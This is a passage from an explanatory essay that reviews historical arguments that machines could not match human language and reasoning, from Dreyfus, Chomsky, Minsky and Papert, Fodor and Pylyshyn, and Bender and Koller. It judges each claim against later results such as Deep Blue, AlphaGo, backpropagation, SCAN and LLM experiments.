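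His mechanism premise was that a digital computer can handle only separate, fully explicit pieces of information. The bridging premise was that nothing that works this way can cope with everyday situations, and Dreyfus gave three reasons for it:

1. Any number of facts might matter. A horse race might turn on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. A machine that checked everything would never finish, and one that left things out would sometimes miss the decisive fact.
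2. A program needs to know which facts are relevant. If another program works that out, it needs a further program to tell it what is relevant to its own task, and so on without end unless a programmer steps in.
3. The meaning of a word depends on its context, but the context consists of other words whose meanings are equally unsettled. A machine that has to fix each meaning before the others would go round in a circle.

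Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, replied at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). On the horse race, he pointed out that people also miss decisive facts. He called it the "superhuman human fallacy" to fault machines for lacking an infallibility that nobody has. Against the circle, he offered two equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

One can't fix either x or y first, but adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x = 100 and y = 1. Papert complained more generally that Dreyfus took his own inability to think of a method as evidence that none existed.

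That complaint seems right, and later machines dealt with all three problems. Attention lets a transformer work out the meanings of the words in a passage together instead of one at a time. Training stops the regress because the network learns what is essential from its errors, so nobody has to specify it beforehand. A network also doesn't search a list of the endless facts, though like a person it sometimes overlooks the one that matters.

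One of Dreyfus's smaller predictions failed at once. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one line look longer. Dreyfus wrote that a machine scanning the figure point by point would perceive the lines as equal. Papert answered that some existing programs made the same mistake as people, though not necessarily for the same reason.

### Dreyfus's four areas

Dreyfus turned his argument into forecasts by dividing intelligent activity into four areas. He expected digital computers to succeed in two of them.

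| Area and some of his examples | What he expected | What happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I. Association: memory games, word-by-word translation, mazes solved by trial and error | Programmable | Correct |
| II. Non-formal: riddles, natural language, varied and distorted patterns | "Totally intractable" | *Refuted*: LLMs translate and solve riddles, and neural networks recognise faces and handwriting |
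| III. Simple formal: nim, checkers, theorems in decidable mathematics, reading a typed page | Programmable | Correct: a program had even worked out perfect play in checkers by 2007 |
| IV. Complex formal: chess, go, theorems in undecidable mathematics, complex patterns in noise | Possible to "only a small extent" | *Refuted*: programs beat the best players at chess and go, and AI proves new theorems |

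Dreyfus's correct forecasts for areas I and III were fairly safe, because programs could already do much of what he listed there. His boldest forecast was for area II, where he entered "None" in the table's row for suitable kinds of program. That forecast also took the longest to fail, since computers remained poor at most of the tasks in that area for about fifty years.

In area IV, he distinguished decidable mathematics, in which some mechanical procedure can settle every statement, from undecidable mathematics, in which no such procedure exists. This valid distinction has little to do with whether a machine can prove a particular theorem. A program can look for a proof without any guarantee of finding one, as human mathematicians do. The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 include some in undecidable areas such as number theory.

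The line between checkers and chess was even less secure. Dreyfus wrote that a checkers program could explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves, whereas the possibilities in chess grew too fast. Papert showed that the arithmetic was wrong. Even with only five moves available at each turn, twenty moves give

5²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹³

sequences, and a machine that examined a million of them per second would need three years. Checkers programs had to be selective too, so the two games differed in degree. Papert also complained that Dreyfus never asked what a computer a thousand or a million times larger might do. That question turned out to matter a great deal in chess.

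### From Mac Hack to AlphaGo

Dreyfus wrote that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program in 35 moves in October 1960. He added that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", describing the programs of 1965. People often say instead that he declared a computer could never beat a ten-year-old at chess. The chess.com article *MacHack Attack* says he asserted that no program could do so, and the anthropology blog CASTAC gives a similar account.

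Dreyfus's claims of principle about chess concerned heuristics, the rules of thumb a program uses to decide which moves to examine and how good a position is. He said that a program that discards some moves unexamined will sometimes discard the winning one, so there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. For chess, he called this only a practical objection. His stronger claim was that judging a position is circular. Whether a piece is in danger depends on which pieces defend it, who is attacking and whether a checkmate is possible, all of which depend on which pieces are in danger. He concluded that a program must either cut the definition of danger short and play crudely, or get stuck in a loop and never make a move.

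Papert replied that definitions which refer to themselves are routine in programming. The factorial of a number is an example:

n! = n × (n − 1)!, with 0! = 1

This doesn't run forever, because each step uses a smaller number and the last one is given. A program can likewise work out danger to a limited depth and then stop.

Papert also arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Dreyfus lost in 37 moves in 1967, according to a chess database entry, *Hubert Dreyfus*. Mac Hack examined only the moves that looked plausible and the plausible replies to them. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking six moves ahead produces 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. Keeping seven moves each time would reduce that to 7⁶, or about 118,000. The program considered more moves near the start of each line to avoid falling for simple traps.

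The game proves little. According to CASTAC, Greenblatt remarked that Dreyfus was not a particularly good player, and *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that Dreyfus called himself a "rank amateur" in his later book. But the loss was awkward for him because he had written that no program can play amateur chess. When a newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with that sentence as its only comment, Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. He was right about the wording, and the statement was *true of the named system only*. Papert answered that Dreyfus had used the fact as evidence that digital computers were near their limits, and that it had held for barely two years.

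The claim that a machine using heuristic evaluation must play chess crudely was *refuted* in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by two wins to one with three draws. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on specially built chips. At the end of each line of play, it scored the position by adding up thousands of features, such as king safety, most of which its engineers had chosen and weighted with the help of grandmasters. These scores were crude in the way Dreyfus described, but looking many moves ahead corrects many of the errors, because a piece that the scoring wrongly treats as safe gets captured in one of the lines the machine examines.

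Deep Blue won mainly by counting out, so one could still say that it lacked anything like zeroing in. This is harder to say of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best go players, by four games to one in March 2016. Go has around 250 legal moves in a typical position, and nobody had managed to write good rules for scoring positions. AlphaGo used neural networks instead. One learned to suggest promising moves from about 30 million positions in human games, and improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Another learned to estimate from the whole board who would win. A search then explored the suggested moves, concentrating on the lines that looked best.

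Dreyfus's table gives "global intuition and detailed counting out" as the right procedure for chess and go, which is a good description of how AlphaGo divides the work between its networks and its search. Dreyfus had written that a human player who could hand over the counting to a machine would be a formidable opponent. He was wrong only in thinking that a human had to do the other part. AlphaGo's victories don't settle whether its networks resemble a person's fringe consciousness, which is a question about psychology.

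### What Dreyfus got right

Dreyfus judged the next ten years of AI more accurately than the researchers he criticised. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Dreyfus suggested that researchers meet in November 1967 to compare these predictions with what had happened. By then a program could beat Dreyfus at chess, but none could seriously challenge a master. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. In 1996 a program settled the Robbins conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Whether the music prediction has come true depends on which critics one asks, and most theories in psychology still do not take the form Simon predicted.

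Dreyfus was also right to distrust reports of progress, although he got some details wrong. He mocked a claim that Herbert Gelernter's geometry program had found a new proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, noting that the proof dated back to Pappus, around AD 300. Papert explained that Gelernter had not claimed this. The proof came from a set of rules that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky had written and people had worked through by hand before anyone wrote the program.

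Most importantly, Dreyfus saw that programs built from explicit, handwritten rules would have great trouble with language and with varied patterns. Papert denied that the field had stagnated, yet the rule-based programs he cited as progress did not grow into general systems for language or vision. Armstrong and colleagues also rated Dreyfus highly for this in their 2014 study of AI predictions. If his claim is only that handwritten rules can't do what people do in area II, it is *standing*.

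### Whether neural networks are the "different sort" of computer

Dreyfus left open the possibility of intelligent machines. He wrote that progress in areas II and IV "must await computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only prototype was the human brain. Neural networks are inspired by the brain, so one might say he was asking for them. He also quoted with approval the mathematician Claude Shannon, who wanted a computer that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" and whose individual components had no simple, easily described functions. That description fits neural networks rather well.

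But the paper's wording contradicts this defence. Dreyfus called for "non-digital automata" and wrote that a digital computer lacks ambiguity tolerance "by definition". LLMs run on digital chips that multiply and add numbers of limited precision, one discrete step after another. Dreyfus granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain, but dismissed the idea because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. Machines can now do the tasks in area II without simulating a brain in that detail. He also knew of a program that generated and adjusted its own tests for recognising letters, and he classed it as rigid. The argument as published is therefore about digital computers, and it is *refuted*.

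Dreyfus went wrong because he confused two levels of description. The chip handles only explicit numbers, but the system running on it doesn't have to represent a sentence or a face as a list of explicit facts. In a neural network, thousands of numbers together can represent a vague similarity between two words, without any single number standing for a definite feature. Papert made much the same point when he wrote that "x + y" is perfectly definite as a string of symbols but indefinite as a number.

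Dreyfus later said that he had never claimed such achievements were impossible for AI. That is true of machines in general, but it is hard to reconcile with his use of "totally intractable" about digital computers. He also came to treat neural networks as a separate case. In *Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, welcomed them as an alternative to handwritten rules but doubted that they would generalise as people do. They suggested that a network might need the size and initial wiring of a human brain, and that it would have to have a humanlike body and human needs and emotions to learn humanlike associations from its own experience. LLMs have neither a brain's wiring nor a body, yet they generalise well enough to translate new texts and answer new questions. The brothers' suggestion is therefore *refuted* as a condition for using language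 competently, though it could still be true as a condition for generalising exactly as a person would, including making the same mistakes.

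## Learners that only record statistics or associations: from Chomsky to tests of neural networks

The Dreyfus brothers' doubts about neural networks belong to an older family of objections, directed at machines that learn from examples instead of following handwritten rules. According to these objections, such a machine only records how often things occur, or which things occur together, and language and thought require something more. The most famous example is a pair of word strings that the American linguist Noam Chomsky published in 1957:

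1. Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
2. Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" are both nonsense, but English speakers can tell at once that only the first is grammatical. Chomsky thought it fair to assume that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. He concluded that any statistical model of grammar would reject both as equally remote from English. He also pointed out that someone may never have encountered either "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile", yet still know that only "whale" fits.

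The mechanism premise is that a statistical model relies only on frequencies. The bridging premise is that frequencies cannot distinguish between two things that have never happened. The second premise is true of the simplest n-gram model, which gives every unseen phrase a probability of zero.

### Pereira's test

Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, pointed out that statistical models don't have to work this way. Smoothing methods reserve some probability for phrases that haven't occurred, and one such method, due to Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, appeared in 1953, four years before Chomsky's example. But a crude method that falls back on the frequencies of single words would still give both strings the same score, because they contain the same five words.

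Pereira used a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, but made the prediction pass through a small number of word classes:

P(next word | current word) = Σ P(c | current word) × P(next word | c)

The sum runs over 16 classes, c. Nobody defined the classes in advance. Training adjusted the probabilities to fit newspaper text, and words that occur in similar positions tend to end up in the same class.

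Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a class of mostly nouns follows "green" 40 percent of the time, and that "ideas" accounts for one in a thousand words of that class. The model then gives "ideas" a probability of at least 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004 after "green", even if the two words never occurred together in the training text. In the reversed string, "green" follows "ideas", and adjectives seldom come straight after plural nouns. Using classes also makes the model easier to train, because it needs only about 2 × 16 × 20,000 = 640,000 probabilities, while a vocabulary of 20,000 words has 400 million possible pairs.

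The grammatical string came out about 200,000 times as likely as its reversal. An advantage of about 21 to 1 at each of the four word-to-word steps would produce this ratio, since 21⁴ ≈ 194,000.

Chomsky's claim about "any statistical model" is therefore *refuted*, and by a model far simpler than an LLM. The test used only one pair of sentences, but Chomsky had chosen the pair himself. He was more careful in a footnote, where he did not rule out a more elaborate relation between statistics and grammar but said that every suggestion he knew of had obvious flaws. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) accepts that language models falsify his wording, but argues that his real target was a "narrowly Humean" theory of learning, which has no account of how a learner generalises. If so, he and his critics largely agree, because every useful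 language model generalises somehow.

Chomsky also observed that a list of word strings ranked by probability would have grammatical and ungrammatical ones scattered throughout. This is still true, since a common mistake like "I could of gone" can be more probable than a correct sentence full of rare names. Researchers therefore compare strings that differ in only one respect. For example, they check whether a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". Millière and Buckner report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that modern models do well on a wide range of such tests. Even models trained only on text in which the verb comes right after its subject can choose the correct verb when many words separate the two.

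Another argument in Chomsky's book has held up better. He concluded that no machine with a fixed number of internal states, moving from one state to another as it produces each word, can produce all the sentences of English and nothing else. English lets people put a sentence between "if" and "then" or between "either" and "or", and that sentence can contain further pairs of the same kind. To close every pair correctly, the machine has to keep track of which ones are open and in what order. Ten open pairs can come in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different orders and twenty in more than a million, so at some depth there are more orders than states and the machine must confuse two of the orders.

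N-gram models are machines of this type, so this claim about them is *standing*, and it will remain so because it follows from a proof. But the limit matters little in practice, because people also lose track after a few levels of nesting. Chomsky had already objected that a machine limited to a few levels would be too complex to be of much interest. That is a fair objection if a linguist has to draw the machine by hand, but it matters less for a network that learns its weights in training.

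### Learning grammar from as little text as a child hears

LLMs learn from far more text than any child hears, so their success does not settle a better argument for Chomsky's view, the poverty of the stimulus. English speakers turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Will the dog that can swim bark?" by moving the main auxiliary verb, "will", to the front. A child who moved the first auxiliary instead would say "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Most questions that children hear fit both rules, and by one estimate fewer than 0.1 percent of the sentences adults say to them show which is right. Yet children settle on the correct rule by about age five. Chomsky concluded that they must be born with constraints specific to language.

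Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested whether networks without such constraints could learn from about as much language as a child hears. Estimates of the number of words a child hears by age five range from about 6 million to 60 million. They trained models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words, with transcribed speech making up about three quarters of the smaller collections. They tested the models on four constructions, including the rule that allows "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?"

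The neural networks performed above chance after only 10 million words, but as the amount of text grew they learned less efficiently than children do. Building in three biases meant to resemble those of human learners improved the models' grammar overall but did not consistently help with these constructions. The comparison with children is rough because the studies of children used different tests.

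These results count against the claim that only a learner with innate grammar could acquire such rules. They don't show that children lack innate grammar, since two learners can reach the same result in different ways. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, goes further, arguing that recent computational advances have undermined the ideas underlying Chomsky's approach. That seems right about what can be learned from data, but whether children learn this way is a separate question from how machines behave.

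### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

In March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release, Chomsky renewed his objection in the New York Times. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) described programs like ChatGPT as a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" with "ineradicable defects". Their example was "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. They wrote that the programs "may well predict, incorrectly," that John refuses to talk to anyone.

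They reasoned that a program could generalise from the wrong pattern. Dropping "an apple" from "John ate an apple" leaves "John ate", which means that John ate something or other. By analogy, dropping "Bill" from "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" should give a sentence about John not talking to someone or other. But English also has sentences like "The soup is too hot to eat" and "The box is too heavy to lift", where the soup is what someone would eat and the box is what someone would lift. A program that learns from text also learns from sentences like these, and the essay gives no reason why it would follow the misleading analogy instead.

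The essay also doesn't report that anyone asked ChatGPT about the sentence. Aaronson did so soon after the essay appeared, and reported in *The False Promise of Chomskyism* that ChatGPT seemed to identify correctly from context whether the words were a complete sentence or a fragment. In a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), another user quoted ChatGPT's explanation that John "is unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions", which is the right reading. These trials were informal, but the example was supposed to show a defect that no amount of data could remove, so as a forecast about this sentence it is *refuted*.

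Chomsky and colleagues also wrote that these programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". Researchers soon found that GPT-4 could give coherent, though imperfect, analyses of simple linguistics problems and comment on ambiguities. Progress on harder problems took longer. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues tested o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. It failed to generalise basic rules of phrase structure and had trouble with sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine but has no clear meaning. Many people also miss the problem with that sentence at first, and o3-mini-high is now an old model, so these failures are weak evidence of a permanent limit.

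### Languages that people could not learn

The essay also makes a more unusual argument, that LLMs are flawed because they can learn too much. Chomsky holds that people are born able to learn only certain kinds of language. For example, no known language has a rule that depends on counting to the fourth word. The essay claims that LLMs learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility", and concludes that we can learn nothing about human language from them. The main experimental evidence at the time was a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, who found that an older type of neural network easily learned verb agreement even from partly reversed sentences.

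Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on altered English. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, some reversed all or part of it, and some moved the verb's ending four words to the right. "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", where S marks a singular verb. They measured learning by perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

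Ordinary English was the easiest to learn, and randomly shuffled English was by far the hardest. But the differences were much smaller for reversed sentences, and Kallini and colleagues called them "quite minimal" for displaced verb endings. In a closer test, the models predicted the endings better when they came directly after the verb. The researchers thought this was because the models, like people, are biased towards languages in which words that help to predict each other are close together.

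Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objected that this test did not separate the effect of counting from the effect of distance. The normal ending is next to its verb and the displaced one is four words away, so the displaced ending might be harder to predict just because it is further away. Linguists claim that people can learn rules that link distant words through the structure of a sentence, but not rules that link them by counting. A test of this claim would have to compare a counting rule with, for example, a rule that puts the ending after the verb's object, however long the object is.

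Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, pointed out that the hardest languages to learn were random or had a different word order for every sentence length, which would make them difficult for any learner. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, then repeated the experiment with more kinds of alteration and nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. In most cases GPT-2 learned the real language and its altered version equally easily, and sometimes did better on the altered one.

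*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to models with up to 14 billion weights. The table gives the increase in perplexity compared with unaltered English.

| Change to English | GPT-2 (small) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| New random order for each sentence | 83.9% | 39.3% |
| One fixed order for each sentence length | 58.3% | 17.0% |
| Every second token first, then the rest | 30.3% | 10.1% |
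| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| Verb ending four words late | 32.9% | 1.2% |

Among the Qwen models, the gap for randomly ordered sentences grew with model size, from 33.6 percent for the smallest to 39.3 percent for the largest, as expected when the order has no pattern to learn. The other gaps mostly shrank. But the larger models had already learned ordinary language before this training, so they may only have needed to learn how to undo each change, which is easier than learning a strange language from scratch.

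Tests refute the claim of "equal facility" for impossible languages in general, but mainly with languages that nobody should expect a machine to learn. The claim is close to true for reversed sentences and counting rules. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, now describe the evidence from some studies as mixed and propose making the models more like people, for instance by limiting their memory for earlier words. These findings matter for whether LLMs are good models of the human mind, but they give no reason to expect LLMs to use English badly, because being able to learn backwards English as well doesn't make a learner worse at ordinary English.

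### One threshold unit and XOR

In the late 1950s the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify patterns by adjusting the weights of a single layer of connections. The best-known objection to early neural networks came from Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who had defended AI against Dreyfus. Their book *Perceptrons* (1969) analysed such machines and supported the objection with proofs, whereas Chomsky had relied on examples.

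The simplest example of what they found involves a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The unit multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂ and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The task is XOR ("exclusive or"), which means that the unit should output 1 when exactly one input is 1. This gives four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so t ≥ 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
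- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the conditions for w₁ and w₂ gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

A second layer solves the problem. Let unit A output 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, meaning at least one input is 1, and let unit B output 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, meaning both are. A final unit outputs 1 if A − B > 0.5.

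| x₁ | x₂ | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert proved much more general results about perceptrons whose single trained layer combines the outputs of fixed detectors. For example, such a perceptron can tell whether the number of black dots in an image is odd only if at least one detector looks at every dot. If each detector looks at no more than a fixed number of dots, the perceptron cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece once the image is large enough. These theorems are correct, so they are *standing* as claims about machines with one trained layer.

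Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute logical functions. Minsky and Papert knew this, although people sometimes cite their XOR proof as though it had shown that neural networks in general can't do logic. The difficulty was training the units between the input and the output, which nobody then had a good way to do. A threshold unit's output jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change in a weight usually makes no difference to the error and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

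Minsky and Papert had no theorem on this question. They wrote that the perceptron's virtues might not carry over to machines with many layers, and called for research to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They were unusually open that this was a guess, and it is *refuted*. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which replaces the perceptron's abrupt jump in output with a smooth curve and works backwards from the error to find how much each weight contributed to it. Their networks learned XOR, and almost every neural network in use today relies on the same method. In 1988 Minsky and Papert still doubted that methods that worked on small problems would scale up to large ones, and there was little evidence then either way.

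### Systematicity and the training range

Backpropagation made neural networks popular again, and in 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published an influential argument against them as models of the mind. They pointed out that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. It is easy to explain if thoughts are built from symbols, because the two thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement. But an associative network could have a unit for the first thought and none for the second. If it handled both, that would be a lucky result of its wiring or training.

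Millière and Buckner describe the argument as a dilemma. Either neural networks fail to be systematic, or they are systematic because they implement a system of symbols, in which case the symbols explain the systematicity and the network is just the hardware.

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a guarantee of systematicity, which is a lot to ask. A system of symbols doesn't guarantee it either, since a programmer could write a rule that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". The argument works only if the rules must also treat every name alike, and a defender of networks could add a similar condition about how a network is built or trained. Even if the demand is too strong, it is reasonable to ask whether networks in fact recombine what they have learned.

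In 1998 Gary Marcus gave a simple example of a neural network failing to generalize as a person would. He trained the network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. A person who sees that 1010 gives 1010 and 0110 gives 0110 will expect 1111 to give 1111. The network typically answered 1110.

The way backpropagation works explains this mistake. It changes a weight on a connection by an amount proportional to the signal coming in:

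change in weight = −(learning rate) × (error signal) × (input)

The last digit of the input was always 0 in training, so the weights leading from it never changed. The output unit for the last digit was right every time it produced 0, so it learned to produce 0 whatever the input. What the network learned about the other digits couldn't help, because each digit had its own weights. Marcus concluded that networks of this type don't learn a rule such as "copy whatever is there" and can't be relied on outside the range of their training. He accepted that one could build a network that applies operations to variables, and he was arguing against theories that tried to do without such operations.

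His argument is *true of the named system only*. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so what it learns about copying in one place carries over to others. Any current LLM can copy 1111. It is harder to say whether LLMs are reliable outside their training range in general, because their training text is so broad that few tasks are clearly outside it.

### SCAN and a network that learned to recombine

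To get around this, researchers use small artificial languages and choose exactly which examples the network is trained on. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands that a network has to translate into actions. "Walk" becomes WALK, and "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the standard type for such tasks.

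When the test commands were a random sample, the networks got more than 99 percent right. Lake and Baroni then trained them on "jump" only by itself, along with many combinations of other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run and look". A person could immediately work out "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2 percent of the new "jump" commands right. When the same test was done with "turn left", the networks got about 90 percent right, probably because the action for turning left also occurs in many other commands in the training set. When the test commands needed longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best score was about 21 percent. The networks' success depended on which examples they had seen, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected.

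Later models overcame these failures in several ways. In 2022, for example, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI language model 14 worked examples and prompted it to break each command into smaller ones before translating it. The model got at least 99 percent of SCAN right, including the longer commands. The test had been public for years, so the model might have seen some of the answers. But memorisation can't be the main explanation, because the same model got only 16 percent right when prompted to write out its steps without first breaking up the command.

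In 2023, Lake and Baroni themselves published a solution in Nature, called meta-learning for compositionality, that needed no large language model. They trained a small transformer on a long series of tiny invented languages, rather than on one language with fixed meanings as in ordinary training. In one language, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "do it three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. In the next, the same words would mean something else. The network saw a few examples from each language and had to interpret new combinations of words. Because the meanings kept changing, it couldn't succeed by memorising them and had to learn to work them out from the examples.

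Lake and Baroni gave the same type of puzzle to 25 people, who followed the rules perfectly in 80.7 percent of their answers. The network did so in 82.4 percent. It also made similar mistakes, such as treating each word as if it stood for exactly one symbol, but this is less surprising because its training had included answers with mistakes like these. Another version of the network made errors on fewer than 1 percent of SCAN's new "jump" commands, but it failed on every command that needed a longer output than those in training.

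Millière and Buckner distinguish between putting a familiar word into a familiar structure and handling a structure that never occurred in training. Standard transformers do the first almost perfectly in artificial tests, but an influential 2022 study found that they failed almost completely at the second. For example, they couldn't handle "the cat on the mat in the room in the house" after training only on shorter chains. A 2024 study attributed part of this failure to quirks in the test's answer format, and found that transformers improved significantly once researchers removed them.

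Other researchers have found weaknesses in Lake and Baroni's network. Millière and Buckner report that it fails on trivial variations of structures it has learned and that its success depends on which label is paired with which meaning. It also can't handle more repetitions than its training examples contained. Some of this work dates from 2025, so the problem is not limited to the recurrent networks of 2018. But these are small networks trained on artificial languages, and their failures are weak evidence of what an LLM trained on trillions of tokens can do.

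### Whether a successful network merely implements symbols

Whenever a neural network succeeds at a task such as interpreting "jump twice" after learning "jump", Fodor and Pylyshyn's defenders can reply that it must have implemented a system of symbols, so their theory was right. A failure would also have confirmed the theory, so it seems impossible to refute when defended this way.

The reply that a network merely implements symbols is no objection to what networks can do, because a network that implements symbols can do whatever those symbols allow. Nobody programmed rules for "twice" into Lake and Baroni's network or into the LLM that solved SCAN. If training on examples can produce a system of symbols, learning by association is no reason to expect a network to fail at tasks that need symbols. The claim that associative learners can't recombine familiar words in new ways is therefore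 *refuted*, but the claim that nothing in their design guarantees that they will do so is *standing*.

The reply can be tested as a theory of how a successful network works, provided that its defenders say beforehand what counts as a symbol. A true rule for repetition should work for five repetitions if it works for three, and it shouldn't matter which label stands for which colour. Lake and Baroni's network does well without meeting either condition. It seems to be neither a failure nor a full system of symbols, a possibility the dilemma leaves out. People scored 80.7 percent, so they aren't perfectly systematic either. Defenders of the reply can answer that people know the rules and make mistakes only because of limited memory or attention, but defenders of networks can then say the same about the network's mistakes.

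Looking inside the networks is a better way to find out. Researchers have found that some language models represent which person has which property by adding a shared marker to the vectors for both, much as a program stores values in variables. Millière and Buckner conclude that transformers can learn systematic computations, but that people still disagree about whether this amounts to the kind of symbol system Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. If they disagree only about what to call the mechanism, settling the question won't change which sentences the network can interpret.

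## Models trained only on text: the octopus, the stochastic parrot and the prompts they were said to fail

Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to the way a neural network combines words. A newer objection is about training a network only on text. An LLM trained this way may process the word "coconut" in a million sentences, but it has never seen, held or eaten a coconut. In July 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that such a system cannot learn what words mean.

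### Form, meaning and the octopus

By form, Bender and Koller mean the parts of language that one can observe, such as ink on paper, sounds or the bytes in a file. By meaning, they mean the relation between a form and what the speaker wants to convey with it, which they call communicative intent. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, meaning is a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Intents are usually about something outside language. Someone who asks for water, for example, wants a drink. Training text supplies only the expressions, so a language model gets one half of each pair of expression and intent. The mechanism premise is that the model receives only form. The bridging premise is that no learner can work out a relation from one side of it, however much data it has.

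Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

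Bender and Koller accept that the octopus might get through small talk. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can only give the kind of vague praise that B used to give. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to defend herself. Bender and Koller say that the octopus could not give useful advice.

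Searle assumed that the man in the Chinese room would pass every test, whereas Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail one, so they are making a claim about capability as well as mentality. The capability claim is imprecise. In *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), an analysis of the debate, the language researcher Julian Michael points out that they say only that such a system would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", without saying which. Bender wrote in an online discussion of the paper that the point "isn't really whether O [the octopus] could fool A" but what is missing from the octopus's input.

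### The bear and the sum

In the appendices, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a plea for help from someone who is being chased by a bear and has only sticks. GPT-2's completions mostly did not form coherent advice, and they said this was because GPT-2 does not know the meaning of the sentences it generates.

Bender and Koller also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. The completions were wrong or gave no answer. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any language model trained only to predict text. This was a prediction about all such models, whereas in the bear appendix they described only one.

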